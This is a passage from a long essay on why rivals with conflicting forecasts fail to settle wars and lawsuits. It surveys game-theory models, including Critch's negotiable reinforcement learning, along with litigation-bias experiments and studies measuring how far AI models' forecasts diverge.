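The theorem does remove one motive for fighting. If A knows that nothing will change B's forecast, A gains nothing from battles meant only to change it.

### Fighting to convince

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) keeps the same game but lets each player revise its beliefs after seeing who gets to propose. The beliefs work like the tallies in the war over ten forts, with proposals in place of battles. A starts as if it had made eight of the last ten proposals, and B starts as if A had made only two. Learning gives each player a reason to wait, because each expects to make most of the offers and expects the other to notice and lower its demands.

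Yildiz proves that the players will settle at a date fixed from the start, whatever happens before then. If each round destroys 1 percent of the prize, Yildiz's formulas put that date between 10 and 13 rounds away, and solving the game backwards gives 11. Waiting that long destroys about a tenth of the prize. The players' estimates are still 29 points apart when they settle, and by Yildiz's definition their optimism would not become negligible for another 573 rounds. They settle because they are now learning too slowly to make another round worthwhile.

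If their tallies were ten times as long, with A starting from 80 proposals in 100 and B from 20 in 100, they would still disagree by 60 percentage points at the start. But they would settle immediately, because each would know that a few more rounds could hardly change the other's beliefs.

The same tallies show how fighting could be a method of persuasion. If A starts from eight imaginary victories in ten, it expects to win eight of the next ten real battles, which would raise B's estimate of A's chance in a battle from 20 to 50 percent. B expects A to win only two, which would lower A's estimate from 80 to 50 percent. Each side thinks that ten battles will persuade the other that the odds are even, and they can't both be right. With the longer tallies, A would expect ten battles to raise B's estimate only from 20 to about 25 percent. On this theory, a government that fights to persuade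 has more reason to fight an open-minded enemy than a dogmatic one.

Yildiz's game omits part of what real battles do, because neither player can seize the prize. In Smith and Stam's model, every battle transfers a fort as well as supplying evidence, so a government may fight on without expecting to convince anyone. Yildiz's own example is closer to diplomacy. In the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, an American proposal that resembles one side's terms in effect gives that side the right to propose. If the other side refuses it, the conflict continues, and both learn something about the mediator. This seems a plausible reason for some of the delay, though Yildiz does not test it against the history.

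### Betting on the result

The players in these two games can offer each other only fixed shares. Yildiz (2002), in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, lets them make *contingent agreements*, whose terms depend on a later event that both sides can check. If the players can write every useful contract of this kind, including bets on whatever they disagree about, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium and usually the only one. Yildiz concludes that earlier theories in which optimism caused delay rest on an implicit assumption that the parties cannot bet.

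In one of his examples, two investors each own an asset. Each is almost certain that their own asset will be the safe one, which pays 16, and that the other will pay 9 or nothing with equal probability. Both dislike risk and value a payment at its square root. If they can trade only shares in the assets, they reach no agreement at first and expect payoffs of 4 and about 4.2. A contract that gives both assets to whoever turns out to be right is worth 4.5 to each of them, so they would prefer to sign it at the start.

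Rivals can replace a war in the same way. Suppose A gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning, B gives A 40 percent, and fighting over a $100 prize would cost each side $10. War is worth $70 to A and $50 to B, so no fixed split of the $100 can satisfy both. Now suppose they could hold a free contest for the whole prize, which A would win exactly when it would have won the war. The contest is worth $80 to A and $60 to B, so both prefer it to fighting.

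The contest gives both sides the odds they expect from war without the cost of fighting, so it is better for both however far apart their forecasts are. In Fearon's example, two players who are both certain of victory would each expect $80 from war and $100 from the contest. The bargaining range contains only fixed divisions, so peace may still be possible when the range is empty.

### What would make the loser pay

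A contest doesn't have to resemble a war to be attractive. Let r_A be A's estimate of its chance of winning the contest, and r_B be B's estimate of A's chance. Together they expect 1 + r_A − r_B from a contest in which the winner takes everything. For this to be at least as much as they expect from war,

r_A − r_B ≥ (p_A − p_B) − (c_A + c_B).

In the example, the right side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Any event about which A and B disagree by at least 20 points in the required direction could in principle provide the gains, even an election in a distant country. A realistic simulation would provide none if both sides predicted the same result. The two governments that watched a long series of war games were in this position. They came to expect the same results from future games but still disagreed about the war.

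A bet on a distant election is hard to enforce. If A loses, it is supposed to hand over the whole prize, but A has learned nothing about the war from the election and still values fighting at $70. Without a court or a stronger power to enforce the bet, A will probably attack. War has an advantage as a way of settling a bet because the winner can often collect without the loser's cooperation.

If both sides believe that a contest perfectly predicts who would win the war, its result needs no outside enforcement. The loser now expects to lose the war too, and would rather give up the prize than pay another $10 for nothing. An imperfect predictor may not be enough to make the loser concede. Suppose both sides agree that a trial between small forces would predict the winner of the war with the accuracy shown in the table.

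| Accuracy of trial | Result | A's forecast that A wins the war | B's forecast that A wins the war | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A wins | 97% | 86% | $87 | $96 |
| 90% | A loses | 31% | 7% | $21 | $17 |
| 95% | A wins | 99% | 93% | $89 | $100 |
| 95% | A loses | 17% | 3% | $7 | $13 |

If the trial is 90 percent accurate and A loses it, the two sides still can't reach a deal, but at 95 percent they can reach one whatever the result. They could agree beforehand that A gets $95 if it wins the trial and $10 if it loses. A expects about $75 from this agreement and B about $55, so both prefer it to war, and neither would gain by breaking it once they know the result. With these forecasts and costs, the trial has to be a little over 92 percent accurate for the loser to pay willingly.

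It is hard to think of a trial that would come so close. A contest between two small units leaves out allies, supply lines and public patience, which often decide long wars. It may also reveal secrets, as a fair demonstration of Japan's plans would have done in 1904. A trial with real weapons could start the war it was meant to replace.

A computer simulation avoids that danger, but two general staffs that disagree about how wars work will also disagree about the simulation's rules. If B thinks the simulation rewards a reckless advance that would fail in a real war, losing to that advance won't lower its confidence. B will still value war at $50 and refuse to give up the prize. The two sides would have to agree on how to test their theories of war, as two scientists who disagree can design an experiment together. They would have to do so before seeing the result, because afterwards one side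 will have a reason to find fault with the test.

Another approach is to settle in stages, with stakes small enough to give each side time to learn from the results. Suppose A and B divide the prize into ten slices of $10 and hold a separate trial for each. A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning each trial, the same as in the war. If A loses the first slice, it expects $72 from the other nine, slightly more than the $70 it expects from fighting for everything, so it hands the slice over. If it also loses the second and still holds the same forecast, it expects only $64 from the remaining eight and would rather fight. A will keep to the agreement only if the two losses have lowered its forecast to 50 percent or less.

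### Bets that talking should destroy

Some disagreements are a poor basis for a bet. In *Don't Bet on It*, Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) consider two people who have a common prior but disagree because of private information. If each knows what the other could have learned, discussing whether a bet is acceptable will reveal enough to make one of them refuse it. The dice players in Fey and Ramsay's game, who never agree to play, are an example.

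In Aumann's four-state example, the two sides would not complete such a bet. Suppose B, which puts A's chance of winning at 1/3, offers A a ticket that costs $40 and pays $100 if A wins. A puts its chance at 1/2, so both like the price. But B's offer and A's interest reveal as much as their announced estimates did. B then values the ticket at $50 and withdraws the offer.

In the marshes variation, where B thinks the tanks are twice as likely to sink as to cross, B values the ticket at $33 after the same conversation. A still thinks the ticket is worth $50, so they trade.

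Rivals with divergent priors can therefore still bet after sharing everything they know. Offering a bet might also help show which kind of disagreement they have. A rival that keeps refusing reasonable odds on its own victory probably doesn't believe its stated forecast. Accepting the bet is weaker evidence of belief, since a government may accept as a bluff or because it doesn't intend to pay.

When private information stands in the way of a deal, the parties can agree on terms that depend on that information. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study parties whose private information becomes public or verifiable by the time they carry out the agreement, and describe equilibria in which the parties always agree. Russia and Japan could in theory have signed terms that depended on a later inspection of the Japanese army,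 but Japan would have needed some assurance that Russia would still keep to the terms after seeing the army.

### A machine that settles the bet

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how two parties with different beliefs should design a machine that will act for both of them. They might be a couple buying a household robot, or two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system or race to build their own. Each party knows the other's beliefs and has finished revising its own. They must choose a *policy*, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if any change that one party prefers is worse for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs.

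A theorem of Harsanyi's implies that a machine serving two parties with the same beliefs should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that this fails when their beliefs differ. In one example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the machine's sensors will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that they will see it as green. Neither cares about the colour. If the machine gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them has an expected utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No machine with fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

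Under Critch's theorem, a Pareto-optimal machine must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the machine's observations. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the machine observes two trials of A's army. A gives the army an 80 percent chance of passing each trial, and B gives it 40 percent.

| Observation | A's weight | B's weight | A's share of the total weight |
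|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| pass | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 67% |
| pass, then pass | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 80% |
| pass, then fail | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 40% |

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule, but the weights determine how much the machine favors each party's interests as well as how heavily it relies on each party's forecasts. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its share, the best policy divides the prize in proportion to the weights. A would get $67 of $100 after one pass and $80 after two. Both parties accept this in advance because each expects its own predictions to do better. Any other rule would leave out a bet that both wanted to make.

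After two passes, B may regret the deal. B thought this result had only a 16 percent chance, and signed because it expected to gain from the other possible results. It now has $20, but would have had $50 under an even split. B may think it was just unlucky, in which case it has learned nothing that would make it accept the smaller share.

Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in 2018, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, with a simulated machine moving around a grid. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five failed. In a run where every move succeeded, the machine set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes, which had multiplied the first party's weight relative to the second's by about six. The second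 party's estimate of its future reward then fell sharply. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight dropped to zero because it had treated failure as impossible. Desai and colleagues calculated the parties' estimates of future reward because a losing party might be tempted to end the cooperation.

An earlier paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), suggests that making such bets explicit could produce more attractive contracts and treaties, provided that the parties still honour the agreements once the bets are settled. The theorem does not show that they will. It also doesn't specify what weights the parties should start with, and a machine that ignores one party completely can be Pareto optimal. Critch adds that parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. One peer reviewer of the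 later paper, in comments published by NeurIPS (2018), doubted that people would accept an efficient deal they thought unfair, or could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the result descriptive and said that its dynamics could lead to many bad outcomes. A designer who cared only about getting both parties to sign could exploit their different beliefs by having them bet against each other without realising it. Jesse Clifton's proposal that AI developers agree on a prior in advance would avoid such bets by removing the disagreement. If the parties are nations, the one that loses the bet may be able to seize the shared system or switch it off, so the system would need protection against its owners, which the rule for updating its weights does not provide.

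## Evidence from wars, lawsuits and experiments with people

Inspections can help rivals who keep secrets from each other, and bets can help rivals whose priors differ. A mediator choosing between inspections and bets has to know whether the rivals disagree because of secrets, bias or different priors, but can't tell from their forecasts alone. Historians can often find the conflicting forecasts in the archives, but they usually have to infer why the forecasts differed.

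### Two wars with conflicting forecasts

Fearon treats the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as a case of private information, and outsiders' opinions give him some support. Most European observers shared Russia's confidence, so Russian vanity can't be the whole explanation. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, knew more about its army than other Europeans did. If British officers rated Japan's chances higher than French or German officers did, that would be good evidence for Fearon's reading.

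Different priors could also explain these facts. European armies had spent much of the previous century winning wars outside Europe, and observers in Paris and Berlin may have started with a low opinion of any Asian army. Someone with that prior could have read a full and honest report on Japanese training and still expected Russia to win. Secrecy between the two governments also doesn't explain why estimates varied within the Japanese leadership. Few people apart from junior officers seem to have been highly confident, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea.

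The Gulf War of 1991 involved fewer secrets. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the United States and its allies spent more than five months moving forces to the region in front of the world's press. The United Nations Security Council publicly gave Iraq until 15 January to leave, but Iraq stayed. About a week before invading Kuwait, Saddam Hussein had told the American ambassador that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Satellite photographs could not have confirmed or refuted this theory about how wars end.

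American experts working from the same published figures also disagreed, with some expecting hundreds of American deaths and others expecting thousands. Fewer than 200 Americans died in combat. Because these experts were all on the same side, loyalty can't explain why their forecasts differed. But the Gulf War is not a clear case of divergent priors, because the coalition hid its plan to go around the Iraqi defences through the desert, and few outsiders knew how demoralised many Iraqi soldiers were. Saddam may also have expected to lose Kuwait and keep power, in which case he was not especially optimistic about the fighting.

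Both cases would be easier to judge if someone could have changed one thing at a time. The three explanations predict different results.

| Cause of the disagreement | If both sides pool their files | If the experts then change sides | If neutral experts read the pooled file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The gap closes | Nothing changes | They agree with each other |
| Self-serving bias | The gap remains | Forecasts change with the side | They tend to land between the two sides |
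| Divergent priors | The gap remains | Each expert keeps the same forecast | They disagree with each other |

Real disputes may mix all three. No government lets its general staff advise the enemy, but researchers can come closer to making these comparisons in courts and laboratories. An experimenter can also tell an AI model which side it is advising.

### Lawsuits after both sides have opened their files

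Before a civil trial, court rules usually make each party hand over much of its evidence. If the parties don't settle, a judge or jury decides, so outsiders can sometimes learn whose forecast was closer. But *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms* (Seabury and Talley, 2003) cites estimates that more than 95 percent of American civil disputes settle before then. Going to trial is expensive. In a study of asbestos suits cited in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), only 37 cents of every dollar that the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

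The early economic model of settlement is nearly the same as the bargaining model of war. As Danzon and Lillard (1983), in *Settlement Out of Court*, describe it, the plaintiff asks for at least the award it expects at trial minus its legal costs. The defendant offers at most the award it expects plus its own legal costs. If J_P and J_D are the two expected awards and c_P and c_D are the costs, a settlement is possible when

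J_P − J_D ≤ c_P + c_D.

This is the *divergent-expectations* account of failed settlement, which lawyers and economists also call the optimism model. In the competing private-information account, a defendant who knows that its records are clean may refuse a demand that a guilty defendant would accept. Fearon notes that research on lawsuits ran exactly parallel to his argument about war. Early studies attributed trials to different expectations, and later ones attributed those expectations to private information.

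#### Which account fits the trials

Researchers have tried to tell the two accounts apart by studying cases that reach a verdict. A well-known version of the optimism model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, because one-sided cases settle, while private-information models are compatible with almost any win rate. Seabury and Talley warn that the one-half prediction depends on special assumptions about the stakes and how the parties' errors are distributed, so a rate near 50 percent is weak evidence for the optimism model.

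Seabury and Talley tested the two accounts using a 1975 California law that capped malpractice damages for harms such as pain and suffering. The accounts predict different effects of the cap on how often plaintiffs win at trial. Seabury and Talley compared malpractice trials in San Francisco before and after the cap with other trials there and with trials in Cook County, Illinois, where the cap did not apply. Their preliminary results, from data covering 1960 to 1999, fit the optimism model better. They report that the economist Joel Waldfogel reached a similar conclusion in 1998 from federal court cases. But Waldfogel assumed that only defendants had private information. His prediction would reverse if only plaintiffs had it, and there would be no clear prediction if both did.

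The optimism in these models could be a difference in priors rather than an error. Seabury and Talley give each party a bias and assume that both parties know the size of both biases. As the parties see it, the gain from settling is the legal costs they save minus the sum of the two biases. A plaintiff who knows that the defendant's forecast is $30,000 lower, knows why, and still keeps its own forecast behaves exactly like someone with a different prior. So the California evidence counts somewhat against private information as an explanation, but it does not show whether the litigants were biased or had different priors.

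#### Beliefs inferred from malpractice payments

The economists Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang tried to measure the optimism itself. Their paper, *Bargaining with Optimism* (Merlo and Tang 2019), shares its main title with Yildiz's review and applies a similar idea to medical malpractice in Florida, where the law requires a settlement conference before trial. In their model, the doctor makes an offer and the patient accepts or refuses it. Joint optimism is the patient's probability that the patient would win, plus the doctor's probability that the doctor would win, minus one. If we ignore the discount for delay, the parties settle when

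joint optimism × potential compensation ≤ the doctor's remaining legal costs.

With $200,000 at stake and joint optimism of 5 percent, they settle if the doctor would otherwise spend at least $10,000 on a defence.

Nobody asked the patients or doctors what they believed, so Merlo and Tang infer it from how the cases ended. In their model, the doctor offers exactly what the patient expects from a trial, so for a given amount of compensation at stake, a larger payment implies a more confident patient. They use court awards to learn about the compensation, and the share of cases that settle to help infer the two sides' joint optimism.

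Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019) reports that the published analysis covers 6,405 cases between 1984 and 1999. Patients with more severe injuries were more optimistic, while their doctors were more pessimistic. Merlo and Tang also find that joint optimism falls as severity rises. Their preliminary estimates, presented in 2016 and based on 8,765 cases, indicate the rough sizes involved.

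| Injury | Patient's average chance of winning, by patient's estimate | Doctor's average chance of winning, by doctor's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 45.7% | 57.6% | 103.3% |
| Medium severity | 55.8% | 46.6% | 102.4% |
| High severity | 88.4% | 16.1% | 104.5% |
| Death | 90.5% | 12.2% | 102.7% |

In these early figures the two sides disagree surprisingly little. A patient who was badly hurt is confident of winning, and the doctor mostly agrees. Joint optimism falls steadily with severity in the published version, but the totals here don't, so the exact sizes probably depend a good deal on the sample and the method.

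They also can't tell us whether litigants are optimistic. The 2016 version uses a statistical form in which the two probabilities always add up to more than one, so it assumes optimism and measures how much would be needed to explain the failed settlements. The model also excludes the rival explanation, private information, because it assumes that the doctor always offers exactly what the patient will accept, and so must already know what the patient believes. In 2000 the economist Holger Sieg had fitted a private-information model to malpractice records from the same Florida source. Both theories can describe these lawsuits, which suggests that records of payments and verdicts can't show by themselves which one is right.

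### One case file and two roles

An experimenter can control what each side knows. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, one person played a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 over a collision, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real case in Texas, and each knew that the other had read them.

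The lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describe the procedure. A judge in Texas had read the same material as the players and chosen an award, which they did not know. Each player privately predicted the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes they exchanged sealed offers, and if the offers did not overlap, each player paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each player had paid $25,000 in fees. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

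The experimenters varied only when each pair learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant. Some pairs found out before they read the file, and others after they had read it and made their predictions, just before the bargaining. The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Across the group's experiments with this kind of case, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did.

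Priors can't easily explain this. Some people no doubt arrive believing that judges are generous and others that they are stingy, but the experimenters assigned the roles at random, so each view was about equally common among plaintiffs and defendants. Such priors would make some plaintiffs expect more than their opponents and others expect less, but they wouldn't make plaintiffs as a group expect more than defendants. The timing of when players learn their roles is further evidence against priors. A player who learns the role after reading the file has the same information and the same prior as one who learns it before, and differs only in having read the testimony as a neutral.

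The design also addresses another explanation for earlier experiments, in which people with the most slanted predictions were the least likely to settle. A stubborn person might both predict a favourable award and refuse to compromise, without the prediction causing the refusal. Because the experimenter randomly decides who learns their role before reading the file, stubbornness should be equally common in both groups. Autor adds that when players learn their roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for their differing perceptions, as one would expect if the timing affected the outcome by changing those perceptions.

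#### How a role changes the reading

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. After bargaining, the players in the 1995 experiment rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. A plaintiff who thinks the driver's speed is decisive and the motorcyclist's carelessness is trivial can sincerely make a prediction that is far from the defendant's.

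The same thing can happen with evidence outside the file. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania often argue about pay by pointing to comparable districts. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague surveyed both sides, asking which districts each considered comparable. They hypothesized that each side would choose districts that helped its case, and they found that such biases were associated with failed negotiations. Autor notes that the survey answers may have been strategic, and that something else about a district might have caused both the different lists and the strikes. Two general staffs are similarly free to choose which past wars to learn from.

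Stark and Milyavsky summarise earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students are overconfident on average when they represent a client. Experience does little to correct this, because a litigant who loses can blame the judge. Outside advisers may do more. In the arbitration system studied in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2005), expert agents may have moderated the parties' biases in the early years, but later almost everyone hired one, mainly to sway the decision.

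#### The replication

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. In a Bayesian comparison of the hypotheses, the new data shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful because the direction was the same and the players' slanted weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing the role.

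That seems generous, because the replication supports the idea that a role changes how people weigh arguments but leaves real doubt about how many negotiations fail as a result. Bargaining by computer may have been less heated than arguing face to face. If so, the original effect might come partly from how people treat each other and not only from what they predict.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

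*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case file to test whether the bias could be reduced. The players were 98 business students bargaining for points towards a course grade. This time everyone knew their role before reading the file. Half also received a short note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their case and are surprised by the ruling. The note asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case.

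| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list added no facts to the file, yet the gap shrank by more than three quarters, so the gap was not due to private information about the case or to firmly held priors. In earlier experiments, telling players about the bias without asking for a list had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune.

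Plaintiffs read in the note that awards were often lower than they expected, and defendants read that awards were often higher, so some players may have adjusted their predictions to match what they guessed the experimenters wanted. But they were also bargaining for a grade, and the pairs with lists settled faster, so the effect was not limited to their predictions.

#### Deals that were possible but never made

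The legal fees show whether optimism had ruled out a settlement. At the first exchange of offers, a pair could still save $50,000 in combined fees by settling, so by the settlement inequality a deal was possible unless the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by more than that. The predictions of the ten pairs that never settled differed by $41,800 on average. The typical pair that failed to settle therefore started with a small range of settlements that would have left both players better off, by their own predictions.

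That range shrank because each failed exchange used up $10,000 of the possible savings. By the second exchange only $40,000 remained, so a pair $41,800 apart no longer had a deal both would accept. An average pair from the group without lists, $21,783 apart, would have had one through the third exchange but not at the fourth. Players who held out for better terms at the start could find that the costs left to save were too small to cover their disagreement. Wars may carry a similar danger if fighting uses up the costs that a settlement would have saved, although battles also change what each side expects.

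Optimism seems to have done much of its harm by making people bargain hard while a deal was still available, as Slantchev and Tarar argue it does in war. The players' ideas of fairness probably mattered too. In the experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who failed to agree suffered a costly strike, and the strikes lasted longer the more the negotiators' judgments of a fair outcome favoured themselves. A fairness bias can prolong a dispute without any disagreement about who would win, because two people could agree on what a judge would do and still each insist on more.

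### Confidence and attack

People in a lawsuit over a road accident don't face an enemy who may strike first. For the 2006 paper *Overconfidence in Wargames*, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues had people play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated crisis. Before playing, the participants predicted how well they would do compared with the others. On average they expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Both overconfidence and attacks were more common among men.

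This fits Blainey's account of war better than Fearon's, but the experimenters did not control who was confident. Some players may simply have liked fighting, which could have made them both expect victory and attack. The players were also students who had never met and who lost little if they misjudged the game, so they did not face the scrutiny that a general staff would. Overconfidence could still be worse in government. In a later paper on confidence and aggression, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) quote President George W. Bush in 2006 on believing in success: "You can't fake it. You have to believe it." If leaders need sincere confidence to keep their supporters, a political system may favour people who overestimate their chances.

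In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) varied participants' confidence by giving them either an easy or a hard task. People tend to think they have beaten others at easy tasks and lost to them at hard ones. Each participant then bargained with a partner over a sum that depended on their relative performance. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one.

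That is good evidence that confidence causes failures, but it doesn't show that the confidence was irrational. Suppose two players take a test that is equally likely to be easy, so that 90 percent of people pass, or hard, so that 30 percent pass. Neither player knows which it is, and a coin toss breaks ties. A player who passes should think there is a 75 percent chance that the test was easy. Allowing for both kinds of test, there is a 25 percent chance that the other player failed and a 75 percent chance that the other player also passed, which would be a tie. The player who passed therefore has a 62.5 percent chance of winning.

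If both players pass, each correctly estimates that 62.5 percent chance of winning. They are mutually optimistic even though they share a prior and have made no mistake. If both fail, each estimates only about a 31 percent chance. Easy tests produce more double passes, so they would produce more optimism and more failed bargains even among perfect Bayesians. This optimism comes from private information and would disappear if the players told each other their scores. To tell it apart from bias, an experimenter would have to let some pairs compare scores before bargaining.

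### Differences that remain without a side to defend

The motorcycle experiments are known for finding bias, but they also provide some evidence about people who read the same file with little bias. When pairs listed the weaknesses in their own cases, most of the systematic gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions disappeared. The difference within a pair was then about as likely to favour one side as the other, but it was often large. The standard error that Babcock and colleagues report implies that these differences had a standard deviation of about $29,000, nearly as much as the judge's whole award, compared with about $20,000 in the group without lists.

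Nearly all of these pairs settled anyway. When the defendant expected a larger award than the plaintiff did, the range of possible settlements was wider than if they had agreed. When the plaintiff expected more, the $50,000 in fees usually exceeded the difference. If the differences followed a normal distribution, only about 6 percent of these pairs would have had no possible deal at the first exchange. In a dispute with lower costs, the same differences would leave many more pairs with no possible deal.

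Some of these differences may be divergent priors, since both players had the same 27 pages, but others may come from noise or private information. A business student who guesses an award for a small reward may give a different answer the next day. Some students may have relatives who practise law, or may have read about similar verdicts. Fey and Ramsay would count such experience as private information, and the players could share it in a few minutes.

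The experimenters asked for predictions only before the bargaining, so their results can't separate these possibilities. In a better test, neutral readers would make a prediction, make another a week later to measure the noise, and then share everything relevant they know in pairs, with no money depending on who gives way. If their predictions still differed afterwards, and each could explain the other's reasoning to the other's satisfaction, it would be hard to attribute the difference to private information or loyalty. A test about war would also need an outcome for the readers to predict, and each war has only one.

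## Measured disagreement between AI models given the same information

AI models are easier to test than business students. An experimenter can give two models the same file and ask each for a forecast a hundred times, with no memory of its earlier answers, to measure how much its forecasts vary by chance. Two copies of one model are probably the closest existing example of two agents with a common prior. Models from different developers may have different priors because they were trained on different text and rewarded for different answers.

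Suppose governments A and B each consult a model about a war between them. The quantity to measure is the signed gap

g = p_A − p_B,

where p_A is the chance that A wins according to A's model, and p_B is the chance that A wins according to B's. A deal is possible as long as g does not exceed the combined cost of fighting, which is 40 points if war costs each side $20 of a $100 prize and 10 points if it costs each side $5. The sign matters as much as the size. If A's model says 70 percent and B's says 50, g is 20 points. If the governments swap models, g is −20, and they have more room for a deal than if the models had agreed.

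Researchers seldom report how far apart two AI models' forecasts are when both models have the same information. They usually report how accurate models are, or how often models make the same mistakes, and neither figure is enough to calculate the gap.

### Equal accuracy, unequal forecasts

Several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation, which becomes less reliable over time.

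Two systems can disagree widely and still have the same Brier score, the usual score for forecasts, which is the average squared error. Suppose side A wins one war and loses another. One system gave A an 80 percent chance of winning the first war and a 60 percent chance of winning the second, while another gave it 40 percent and 20 percent. Both systems score 0.20, but their forecasts were 40 percentage points apart on both wars.

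Two very accurate forecasters must give similar forecasts, because both are close to the truth. If each has a Brier score of b, the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts (the square root of the average squared gap) is at most 2√b. Guaranteeing a gap of 10 percentage points or less would require b to be at most 0.0025, which is the score of someone who always gives 95 percent to the outcome that occurs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a score of 0.084 for the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus. Two forecasters with that score could still have a root-mean-square gap of up to 58 points.

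### The same wrong answers

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

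In one case, a Google model and a model sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Governments that buy models from different companies for advice may sometimes get nearly the same model.

Models can share wrong answers more often than random picking would predict simply because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible. Agreement was above chance but modest, averaging about 0.17 for pairs of models that wrote most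 alike and about 0.09 for pairs that wrote least alike. Neither study measured probabilities, so two models that chose the same wrong answer might have been 95 percent and 40 percent sure of it.

In Spiro's study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise."

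The figure overstates how similar the forecasts were. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for both models, their errors can be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of all events happen, and two models' forecasts are independent random numbers centered on 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The forecasts would differ by 17 points on average, yet their errors would have a correlation of 0.92.

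Subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels the outcome and leaves the gap between their forecasts. The average squared gap is therefore

s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂ + (b₁ − b₂)²,

where r is the correlation, b₁ and b₂ are the models' average errors, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those errors. Spiro gives r and the average errors, and the standard deviations follow from the Brier scores. The root-mean-square gap comes to about 25 points between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and about 29 points between Gemini and either of the others.

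On 154 of the questions, all three models gave the correct outcome a probability close to 100%, probably in many cases because the result was in their training data. Without those questions, the gaps rise to between 29 and 35 points. These are root-mean-square figures, which a few huge disagreements can raise, so the ordinary gap was smaller. The models are also old, and they received only each question and its background, with no news. Still, if versions of a "single oracle" differ by this much, two governments could fail to reach a deal.

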